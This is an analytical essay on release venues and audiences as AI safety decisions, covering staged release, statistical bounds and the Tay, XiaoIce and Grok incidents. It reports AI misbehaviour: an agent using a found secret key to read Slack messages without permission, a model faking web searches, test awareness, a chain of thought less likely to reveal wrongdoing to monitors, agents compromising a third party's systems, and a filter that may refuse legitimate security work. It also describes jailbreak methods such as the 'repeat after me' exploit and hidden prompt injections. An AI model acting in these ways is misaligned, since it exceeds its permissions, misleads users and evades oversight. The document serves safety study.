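# Choosing where and to whom a new AI system is first released, as a safety decision

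## What a developer decides when it picks a venue and an audience

A company releasing a new AI system has to decide who will use it first and how they will get access. This is partly a commercial decision about who pays and how large the server bill grows. It is also a safety decision, because it determines who will try to break the system, how soon the company hears about faults, and how much anyone knows about the system's behaviour before a larger group gets it. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, lists "staging the access to the model" as an example of a safety mitigation, alongside filtering a model's inputs and training it to refuse.

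Suppose a developer has built an assistant that answers questions, writes code and drafts letters, and is considering four ways to release the same software. It could give the assistant to its own staff. It could invite 1,000 people from a waitlist to use it in a private app. It could sell access to twenty firms after checking who they are and what they want it for. Or it could give the assistant an account on a public social network, where anyone can write to it and read all its replies.

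Suppose an odd phrasing makes the assistant give instructions it should refuse. An employee who finds it knows whom to tell. An invited user might report it or might just close the app. The twenty firms may never find it, because their staff use the assistant for a narrow job under a contract in the firm's name. On the social network, the first person to use the phrasing also shows it to everyone else, including some people who were looking for one like it. The developer has a good chance of working out who typed what in the first three cases, but in the fourth it may have only a pseudonym.

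### Venue, audience and staged release

The release venue is the channel through which people reach a system, such as a private app, an API (an interface through which other programs call the model), a social network or one country's market. The audience is the people or organisations that may use the system, and the rule the developer uses to choose them. A developer can choose the venue and the audience independently. Midjourney, an image generator, reached its users through both a bot on the chat service Discord and a website. An API can be open to anyone with a credit card or to only twenty firms. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) treats the choice between gated and public access as separate from the choice of technical channel.

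A staged release widens in planned steps, by number of users, region, model size or permitted use. An early and much-discussed example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters immediately, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion nine months after the first. OpenAI wanted time to study each size before publishing a larger one, and to let the public get used to machine-written text. It staged the public release by model size, not by audience, so everyone had access from the first day. Four research institutions also studied possible misuse, bias and detection under a separate arrangement. OpenAI gave them the model under a legal agreement, a secure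 interface to the larger versions, or both.

Other plans widen the audience over time. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer that starts with a few selected customers on an API, where it can update or retire every instance of the system, and adds more as monitoring finds nothing alarming. It also describes a developer that offers an API first and publishes the model itself later. Stability AI tried the second approach in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the model leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

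Developers can combine several standard types of release. A closed beta admits a limited number of ordinary users by invitation or waitlist. A trusted tester program gives selected people or organizations early access to find faults. Vetted access is for capabilities the developer judges too dangerous to offer everyone, and is limited to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. A regional launch opens the system in one country or group of countries first. A general release lets anyone who signs up or pays use the system in the markets the developer serves.

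Trusted testers and vetted users can be the same people. A security firm is a trusted tester when it probes a model for weaknesses, and a vetted user when it uses the model to find weaknesses in its customers' networks. The difference has legal consequences in California. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the third party's main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer that deploys a new frontier model must publish a transparency report. On that wording, a closed beta triggers the duty but outside testing does not. Use by the developer's own staff does not trigger it either, because they are not a third party, though large developers must separately send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

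### Safeguards, dates and weights

Three other decisions sit close to the choice of audience, and people often run them together with it.

Safeguards are measures that block or detect misuse of a model, such as trained refusals, classifiers that screen requests and answers, and account monitoring. They limit what any user can get out of the model. In June 2026 Anthropic offered one class of model to two audiences with different safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The public got Fable 5, which passes some high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Organisations already in the restricted programme for Claude Mythos Preview could upgrade to the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative, so Fable 5 might also turn away some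 legitimate security work. A developer can loosen the safeguards if it narrows the audience, so it makes sense to set the two together even though they are different decisions.

Choosing a release date is simpler than choosing a venue and an audience. A company that postpones a launch gains time to test, but unless it also lets new people in, the same testers keep asking the same sorts of questions. Signatories of the EU code who find a model's risks unacceptable may, as necessary, keep it off the market, withdraw it, recall it, or restrict its availability, and only the last of these relates to choosing an audience.

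A developer also decides whether users reach a model on its servers or download its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. A developer that hosts a model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, cut off an account, update the safeguards or shut the model down. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that it loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. The safeguards in that copy may not last long either. Toh and Jain cite work in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Vetting people before they download the weights is still a barrier, but Solaiman considers it unreliable because researchers share files with colleagues and the developer cannot see them do it. A developer can therefore reliably enforce rules about who uses a model only while it runs the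 model itself.

### Three ways of describing access

Solaiman's 2023 paper arranges generative AI systems from 2018 to 2022 along six levels:

1. Fully closed: the system stays inside the developer's organisation, as Google's image generator Imagen did at first.
2. Gradual or staged: it comes out in steps, as GPT-2 did.
3. Hosted: people use it on the developer's servers through a simple interface, as with ChatGPT.
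4. Cloud-based or API: customers' own programs can query it, and sometimes customers can train it further. GPT-3 began this way, with queries only.
5. Downloadable: the developer hands over the weights but keeps back other parts, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: everything is public, training data included, as with BLOOM, a language model from a community of over 1,000 researchers.

Towards the open end of the release gradient, outsiders can audit and study a system more thoroughly, but the developer has less control over the risks. The gradient is a good guide to what a developer releases but is less useful for describing who receives it. A hosted model can serve a hundred people or a hundred million and stay at the same point on the gradient. Staged release is also hard to place on it, because it is a schedule rather than a degree of openness.

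Structured access bears more directly on the choice of audience. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) uses the term for controlled, arm's-length interaction with an AI system, instead of releasing the system openly. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading widely while still letting people use the safe ones. The developer has to restrict what users do with the system and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering it. An API does both reasonably well, because the developer sees the requests and the user never has the weights.

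Solaiman notes that structured access still lets attackers do damage just by sending queries, and that an API gives outside researchers less to work with than a download. She also worries about power, because the company that built the system decides who may have it. Toh and Jain share her concern about power and propose that public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set the tiers of access instead of developers. That regime does not exist yet, so for now the developer usually decides.

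Both of these schemes describe what a developer permits. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that permission alone does not determine who can use a system. It divides access into resourcing (the hardware and money required), technical usability (the skill required) and utility (whether the system does what a person wants, for instance in their language). Anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time, but running even a compressed version locally took at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000 at early-2025 prices. OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-4, but people with no technical training could use it in a browser, so it was more accessible to most people, including those with bad intentions.

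The cost of hardware overstates the gap a little, since people can rent processors or use a copy that another company hosts. But the choice of venue still affects who can use the model. A friendly interface brings in people who could never have set up the model on their own, and some of them will want to misuse it. Good performance in another language makes the model useful to new customers and also to attackers who speak that language, perhaps in a region where few people are available to monitor them.

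### Five properties of a venue

It helps to compare releases by how many users they have, how the developer selects those users, whether the developer can identify them, whether other people see the outputs, and whether the developer can withdraw access.

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues observe that wider access lets more people benefit from a system, but also increases the number of potential bad actors and makes misuse harder to manage.

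A developer can select users by skill, employer, age or location, or admit anyone with a working email address. Aspen Digital, a policy organisation, puts eligibility first among five questions that any public scheme for early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities should answer. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposes tightening access to cyber capabilities as the risk rises, through three approaches called Promote Access, Manage Access and Deny by Default, with priority for defenders even under the strictest. However, a developer that picks experts in the fields it already worries about may exclude someone who would have noticed a different problem.

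A developer can't reliably identify its users by their logins alone, because people share passwords and thieves steal API keys. Stricter identity checks require collecting personal data, which creates a privacy problem.

The visibility of outputs gets less attention than it should. A bad answer in a private chat reaches one person unless that person shares it, whereas on a social network other people can see it immediately. Venues also differ in whether access can be withdrawn, since a host can quickly close an account but nobody can recall a downloaded file.

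The table sets out typical values for each release type, assuming that the developer hosts the model.

| Release type | Number of users | How the developer selects them | Can it identify them? | Do others see the outputs? | Can it withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Size of the workforce | Employment | Yes, by name | Colleagues | Yes |
| Closed beta | Limited, often by a fixed cap | Invitation or waitlist | By account; real identity often unchecked | Only if users share them | Yes |
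| Trusted testers | Few | Ability to find faults | Yes, usually by name | The developer, and readers of any published findings | Yes |
| Vetted access | Few to many | Checked identity and purpose | Yes, often through an organisation | Mostly people inside the organisation | Yes |
| Regional launch | Up to a country's population or more | Location | By account | Depends on the venue | Yes, for one account or the whole region |
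| General release | No planned limit | Sign-up or payment | By account at best | Seldom in a private app; always on a public feed | Yes, but a banned user may open a new account |

A regional launch differs from a general release mainly in how the developer selects users. It excludes people outside the region if the location check works, but it doesn't exclude an attacker who lives within the region.

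The table also omits how deeply each user can examine the system. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, little information and little time, which can make their findings less rigorous. Two developers can both truthfully say that trusted testers examined their model before launch, even if one gave testers a month with the safeguards switched off and the other gave them a weekend with the finished product.

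### Exposure, feedback and evidence

The choice of venue and audience affects safety in three main ways. It determines how many people can try to make the system misbehave, what skills and motives they have, and how far the resulting output spreads. It affects how quickly the developer learns of a fault. It also determines what evidence of safety the developer has when it considers giving more people access.

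These effects often conflict. Keeping the assistant among staff limits exposure, but staff may not ask what strangers would ask, so their good experience is weak evidence of how the assistant would perform with strangers. Releasing it on the social network would reach thousands of strangers and would probably reveal faults quickly, but in public. A developer can supply some of the missing evidence by running its own tests at each step. The EU code's *Safety & Security Chapter* has developers run lighter evaluations at set trigger points throughout a model's life, and names user access as one way to define those points.

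## How the venue determines who attacks a system

The people who try to make a system misbehave are usually a small and unknown fraction of its users. The system's exposure depends on their number, skill and motives, how much effort and risk an attempt involves, whether they can share methods, and whether anyone will see the result. The release venue affects all of these. For instance, an attacker who fails in a private app with verified accounts can lose the account, while an attacker on a public social network can use a throwaway one.

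Attackers with different motives also prefer different venues. Someone who wants help with a crime would rather have a private answer. Someone who wants to embarrass the company or humiliate a stranger needs an audience, so they are mostly drawn to public venues.

### A simple model of exposure

Let m be the number of attackers and q the chance that any one of them succeeds. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

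1 − (1 − q)^m

Each attacker fails with probability 1 − q, so all m of them fail with probability (1 − q)^m. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − q)^m.

If each person who attacks a system independently has a 0.1% chance of breaking it (q = 0.001), the chance that at least one of 50 testers breaks it is about 5%. That chance passes 50% at 693 attackers and is over 99.9% with 10,000.

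A developer can reduce the number of attackers by admitting fewer people, or reduce each attacker's chance of success with stronger safeguards. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards by having Claude Fable 5 pass some risky requests to another model. If each attacker's chance of success fell to 0.00001, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attackers would succeed would be only about 10%.

The model's worst error is assuming that attackers act independently. They read the same forums and try the same tricks, so before anyone succeeds, 10,000 people may make only a few hundred distinct attempts. Once someone succeeds and posts the method, q jumps to nearly 1 for everyone who reads the post. The formula gives the chance of a first success but not the number of people who then repeat it, and that number often determines how much harm follows.

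Testers may also be much better than the public at breaking a system. Fifty specialists who each have a 5% chance of success will break it 92% of the time, about as often as 2,560 casual attackers who each have a 0.1% chance. Companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the faults they report, are trying to buy that kind of skill.

The developer doesn't know q either. If there is a 50% chance that the system has no flaw this crowd could find, the probability of a break levels off at 50% as the crowd grows. q can also change with the venue, because some flaws exist only in the software that connects a model to one channel.

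### XiaoIce and Tay

Microsoft's releases of two chatbots come close to a natural experiment on how the venue determines who attacks a system. On 29 May 2014 it launched XiaoIce, also known as Xiaobing, a companion chatbot with the persona of an 18-year-old girl, on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, a paper by its developers (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), reports that users added it to 1.5 million chat groups within 72 hours. By March 2016 about 40 million people were using it, according to a Microsoft statement quoted in Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*.

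On 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a bot with a similar teenage persona, in the United States. People could talk to it on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reported the next day that Tay had gained more than 50,000 Twitter followers and sent over 96,000 tweets. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, so it had averaged about 100 tweets a minute.

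Microsoft had tested Tay before releasing it. Its apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), describes filtering, user studies with diverse groups and stress tests under a variety of conditions. Microsoft said it had prepared for many types of abuse but had overlooked the specific attack that a coordinated group then used. It did not say what the vulnerability was.

A few hours after Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay, someone on 4chan posted a link to its account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). Their main tool was a "repeat after me" function, which made Tay post whatever a user typed. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes one user who joined in after seeing others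 succeed. Tay refused when the user tried to goad it into an antisemitic remark, but posted the remark when the user used "repeat after me". In another game, Tay circled a face in a photograph and added a caption, and it did the same with a picture of Hitler.

This is the formula's weak point in practice. Tay's ordinary defences may have kept q fairly low for a lone user with no method. But the successful attempts were public and took seconds to copy, so the chance that any of the original testers would find the trick soon no longer mattered.

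People still disagree about how much Tay learned from its attackers. IEEE Spectrum holds that it absorbed some of their language and repeated it unprompted. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found that many of the nastiest tweets were copies, but some were not. For example, when asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* disagrees and blames poor quality control, arguing that Microsoft left in an old rule from an open-source chatbot library. The Gervais reply doesn't settle the matter, because it could have come from the public data Microsoft also used to train Tay. The leftover rule seems to me the better explanation for most of the worst tweets, since it requires no learning.

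The two launches differed in much more than their venue:

| | XiaoIce | Tay |
|---|---|---|
| Language and country | Chinese, in China | English, in the United States |
| Law and moderation | State censorship, which platforms enforce | Few legal limits on offensive speech |
| Who saw the replies | One person or a chat group, and the public on Weibo | Anyone on Twitter, or one person in a direct message |
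| Learning from users | Reused old conversations after filtering them | Disputed |
| Repeating on request | Zhou and colleagues describe no such function | Yes |
| Time in use by March 2016 | Nearly two years | Less than a day |

Commentators' first explanation was censorship. Santa Clara University quotes the journalist Peter Bright, who suggested that China's censorship, and the caution users learn from it, may have protected the bot. Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016) found that WeChat silently blocked messages containing certain keywords for accounts registered to mainland Chinese phone numbers. It blocked more keywords in group chats, where a message reaches more people, than in one-to-one chats.

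Microsoft added its own filters to XiaoIce. People tried to provoke the chatbot, and when asked about toppling the Communist Party, it replied, "Am I stupid? Once I answer you'd take a screengrab" (Lui, 2016, *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*).

Evidence from Japan weakens the censorship explanation. In July 2015, Microsoft launched a sister bot called Rinna in Japan, which doesn't have China's controls on speech, and BuzzFeed News noted that the company had seen nothing like the Tay attack in either country. Rinna ran on the messaging app LINE, so the venue could explain the difference, but so could the language, since few 4chan users speak Japanese.

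Learning from users cannot be the whole difference either. By 2018, XiaoIce took 70% of its responses from its own past conversations, according to Zhou and colleagues. Its developers removed inappropriate content from that store, kept only replies that suited the persona, and used hand-written responses as a fallback. Zhou and colleagues describe the mature system, so the filters in 2014 may have been cruder.

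The repeat function was a serious flaw largely because Microsoft released the bot on Twitter. If a bot repeats a slur in a private chat, only the person who typed it reads it, but on Twitter the same function let strangers publish through a Microsoft account.

Three days after XiaoIce launched, WeChat's owner, Tencent, deleted almost all of the 100,000 accounts that Microsoft had registered for it, according to the South China Morning Post's *WeChat, Microsoft trade fire over 'killing' of chatbot*. Tencent accused Microsoft of creating spam accounts and prompting users to add the bot to group chats, which Microsoft denied (Gao, 2014, *Microsoft cries 'murder' after suspension of Xiaobing robot*). In 2017 Tencent also removed the bot from its QQ service, after a screenshot showed it telling users that its dream was to go to America. Tencent would not give its reasons, according to Reuters'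 *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas* (2017), but that answer, which would have gone unnoticed in the United States, may have been enough to end the release in China.

Comparing Tay with XiaoIce shows that the number of users is a poor measure of exposure to attack. XiaoIce had about 800 times as many users as Tay had Twitter followers, so it should have been in far more danger if every user were equally likely to attack. But with two bots and at least six differences between them, the comparison can't show that the venue caused Tay's failure.

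Microsoft's successor to Tay, Zo, was available only on Kik in December 2016, and people had to request an invitation, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Try With Zo* (2016). ITPro's *Microsoft reveals Zo chatbot as follow-up to Tay* describes the restriction as an attempt to prevent abuse. Tay had also been on Kik, so the main venue Microsoft dropped was the public feed.

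Microsoft also built Zo on XiaoIce's technology and had it refuse to discuss politics. Zo soon talked with more than 100,000 people in the United States and stayed in use until 2019. Microsoft changed the channel, the audience and the safeguards at the same time, so it is unclear which change helped most to keep Zo in use longer.

### Grok's public replies

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, usually replies publicly when a user tags @grok in a post on X (formerly Twitter). Its failures are useful for separating harm caused by hostile users from harm caused by the developer's own changes. One way to do that is to ask whether the harm would have happened if every user had meant well.

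Two incidents in early 2025 would clearly have happened with any audience, because no attacker was involved. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes how, in February, Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had changed the prompt. In May, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball and taxes, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. Limiting the audience would only have reduced the number of people who saw the replies.

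The Grok incident of July 2025 involved both xAI's own instructions and provocation by users. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July the bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of its antisemitic posts followed provocation by a troll using the name Cindy Steinberg, who had called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

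xAI's later statement put more of the blame on the company. The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* quotes it at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated software that fed into the @grok bot, and the update brought back old instructions about how to interpret users' posts. For 16 hours this left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The timing fits, since 16 hours ends at 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July, about when Grok's account began to disown the posts.

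Extremist users supplied much of the material, and xAI's update made Grok echo it. How much the "politically incorrect" instruction contributed is unclear. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model, so testing the model alone, or in a private app without the updated software, could have missed it.

A system's public output can also become input to a later version. When users asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme, according to an xAI statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Those users need not have been hostile, because the incident with the earlier version had already left the material on the web.

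In the image scandal that peaked in January 2026, users only had to ask for the images. Late in 2025 they found that Grok would edit photographs of real people in response to requests such as "put her in a bikini", as The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* describes. An attempt took one short post, the victim's photograph was often already on the network, and the result appeared where the victim and everyone else could see it. Musk at first reposted bikini images of himself and others, which must have spread the idea.

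The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children over 11 days, including 23,000 of children. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly on X, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The estimate for children implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by roughly a fifth in either direction.

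Here q was close to 1 for many requests, so the formula for a first success is of little use. The volume of harm depended on how many people asked. Few would have made these requests if every user had meant well, so hostile users were a necessary part of the cause. But xAI had built a tool that did what they asked and connected it to a public feed full of other people's photographs. X's statement, reported in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), put the responsibility on anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content. That is a reasonable rule for punishing users, but it doesn't explain well why there were so many images.

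The venue also affected which rules applied. Because the images spread on a large social network, the European Commission could investigate under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the law's duties on systemic risk should have helped prevent the scandal. A separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect only in December 2026.

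X restricted the feature on 14 January, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the standalone Grok app was reportedly still undressing people in photographs. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok was still hosting explicit deepfakes. In a private app, images have no instant audience and a working prompt is harder for others to copy, but a user can still save an image and send it to anyone. The harm is also harder to measure there, since the Center's sample covered only what Grok had posted in public.

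## What a trouble-free limited release proves

If a developer runs a closed beta for a month and nobody finds anything wrong, frequent failures are unlikely, but rare ones could still exist. The more heavily people used the system, the rarer any undetected failures are likely to be.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that any one conversation goes wrong, and n the number of conversations in the beta. If the conversations are independent, the chance that none of them goes wrong is (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a clean beta unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the largest value left solves

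(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, means that if there are no failures in n independent uses, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

If 1,000 beta users have 50 conversations each, the beta covers 50,000 conversations. If none goes wrong, the failure rate is probably below 3 in 50,000, or 6 in 100,000. At 100 million conversations a day, a general release could still produce 6,000 failures daily.

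The figure of 6,000 failures a day is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But a system that failed that often at full scale would have about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through this beta without a failure.

| Conversations without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 50,000 | 6 in 100,000 | 6,000 |
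| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million conversations without a failure, as many as the general release would handle in three days. Whether a weaker limit is good enough depends on how serious the failure is. A company could tolerate 6,000 wrong dates a day, but not 6,000 sets of working instructions for a nerve agent.

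A single failure in the beta raises the upper limit on the overall failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a beta with one failure and a beta with none provide fairly similar evidence about that rate.

### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three works only if someone notices every failure, the conversations are independent, and the beta resembles later use. None of these is quite true in practice, and the resulting errors mostly make the system look safer than it is.

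If users report only one failure in ten, the limit is ten times higher, at 60,000 failures a day. One person's 50 conversations also tend to be alike, so they are not independent tests. If a fault appears only with certain people, such as those who write in a particular dialect, the effective sample size is the beta's 1,000 users. The limit is then 3 in 1,000 people, or 30,000 people in a service with 10 million users.

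People who join a waitlist differ from those who come later. Suppose the beta included no children, but 1% of later conversations are with children. Even a trouble-free beta then sets no upper bound on how often the system fails with children. If the system later handles 100 million conversations a day and fails in one of every 100 with children, that is 10,000 failures a day.

How people use a system also changes over time. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in successive ChatGPT models. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's release than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during that time. A trouble-free first month may therefore be weak evidence of how the system will behave in later months.

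Attackers are a bigger problem for the rule because their prompts aren't random. They keep trying until something works and then reuse it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material the model had to work with. Given 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, down from 27% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A beta of ordinary users could easily reach 50,000 conversations without meeting one such attack, so hours of skilled red teaming are better evidence of resistance to attacks than more beta users.

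Some harms take longer to appear than a limited release lasts. If people become dependent on a chatbot after six months, the developer won't see it in a six-week beta, however many users take part.

Other harms fall on people who are not users and have no reason to know about the beta. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an incident in which AI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems. A feedback button inside the product would not have helped that third party.

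Finally, the developer often changes the system between stages. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by 29 September it had added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that works all day without supervision can fail in ways that a chat assistant can't. Even a small change can matter, as when xAI's July 2025 software update made Grok echo extremist posts. Strictly, the developer should restart its count of trouble-free use after every change, even one that fixes a fault found in the beta. That is impractical for most developers, so they rerun a set of tests and assume that the rest of the old evidence still holds.

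### Forecasting from the worst outputs

The rule of three takes into account only whether each conversation failed. A developer can learn more from the same number of prompts by measuring how close each one came to causing a failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. The elicitation probability of that prompt is 1 in 10,000, and a tester who tries it once will almost certainly record a pass.

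The method measures this probability for every prompt in a test set and converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that among the highest scores, the level exceeded by only one prompt in n should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of n. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it to the number of prompts expected after release.

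As an invented example, suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 works once in 100 million tries, and the most dangerous in 1,000 works once in 10,000 tries. These probabilities are 10^−8 and 10^−4, so the exponent halves. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent halves again with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The most dangerous prompt in 10,000 would then work once in 100 tries, and the most dangerous in 100,000 once in ten. A developer that tried each of its 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

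Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote up to 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast how bad the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then checked the forecast.

The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts instead of just the worst ones.

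Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 complete answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for telltale keywords. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

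The method has the same main weakness as the rule of three. Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from 50,000 beta conversations to 100 million a day is a factor of 2,000. Because the line is fitted to ten points, one unusual prompt can move it a lot. I would treat a worrying forecast as a good reason to delay a launch, but a reassuring one as weak evidence for going ahead.

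### Replaying past tasks

Both calculations need prompts that resemble later use, and a developer with an existing product already has plenty. In its replay method, called deployment simulation, OpenAI takes conversations that people had with an earlier model, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and another model grades it. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast, which OpenAI can check after release by grading real replies in the same way.

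Williams and colleagues tried this replay on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They looked at 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, got 7 of the 13 right.

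The replay was less good at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, only 11 of its 20 category forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change, and on average it did no better than that assumption. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues blame this mainly on differences between the replay software and the live product. They estimate that an exact copy would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

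Replay will probably miss failures that are very rare relative to the number of conversations replayed. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The replayed conversations also come from people using an older model, so they won't include what users try once a model can do something new.

Coding agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they read files, run commands and change things on other systems. An unreleased model with access to the live systems could cause the damage that OpenAI is trying to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the systems' responses, using the record of the original task and a copy of the code from that time.

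Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redid the final step from the same starting point. An automated monitor rated any misbehaviour from 1 to 4. A 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

OpenAI reports these results:

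| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
| Flags at severity 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| Tasks where the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test | 9.6% | 2.8% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 34 and 73. In one of Astra's 34 flagged cases, it was asked to investigate duplicate notifications. It found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages, with no sign that anyone had given it permission. Astra did better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol but searched for credentials more often.

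Severity 4 means that the behaviour seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. The monitor flagged no such cases in 54,218 tasks, so by the rule of three the rate is probably below about 1 in 18,000. That would still allow more than 5,000 cases in every 100 million tasks. This estimate also assumes that the monitor would have recognised such a plan.

The monitor judged misbehaviour partly from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI says that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to detect. This probably explains less of the fall at severity 3, since deleting data or bypassing a security control shows up in the model's actions.

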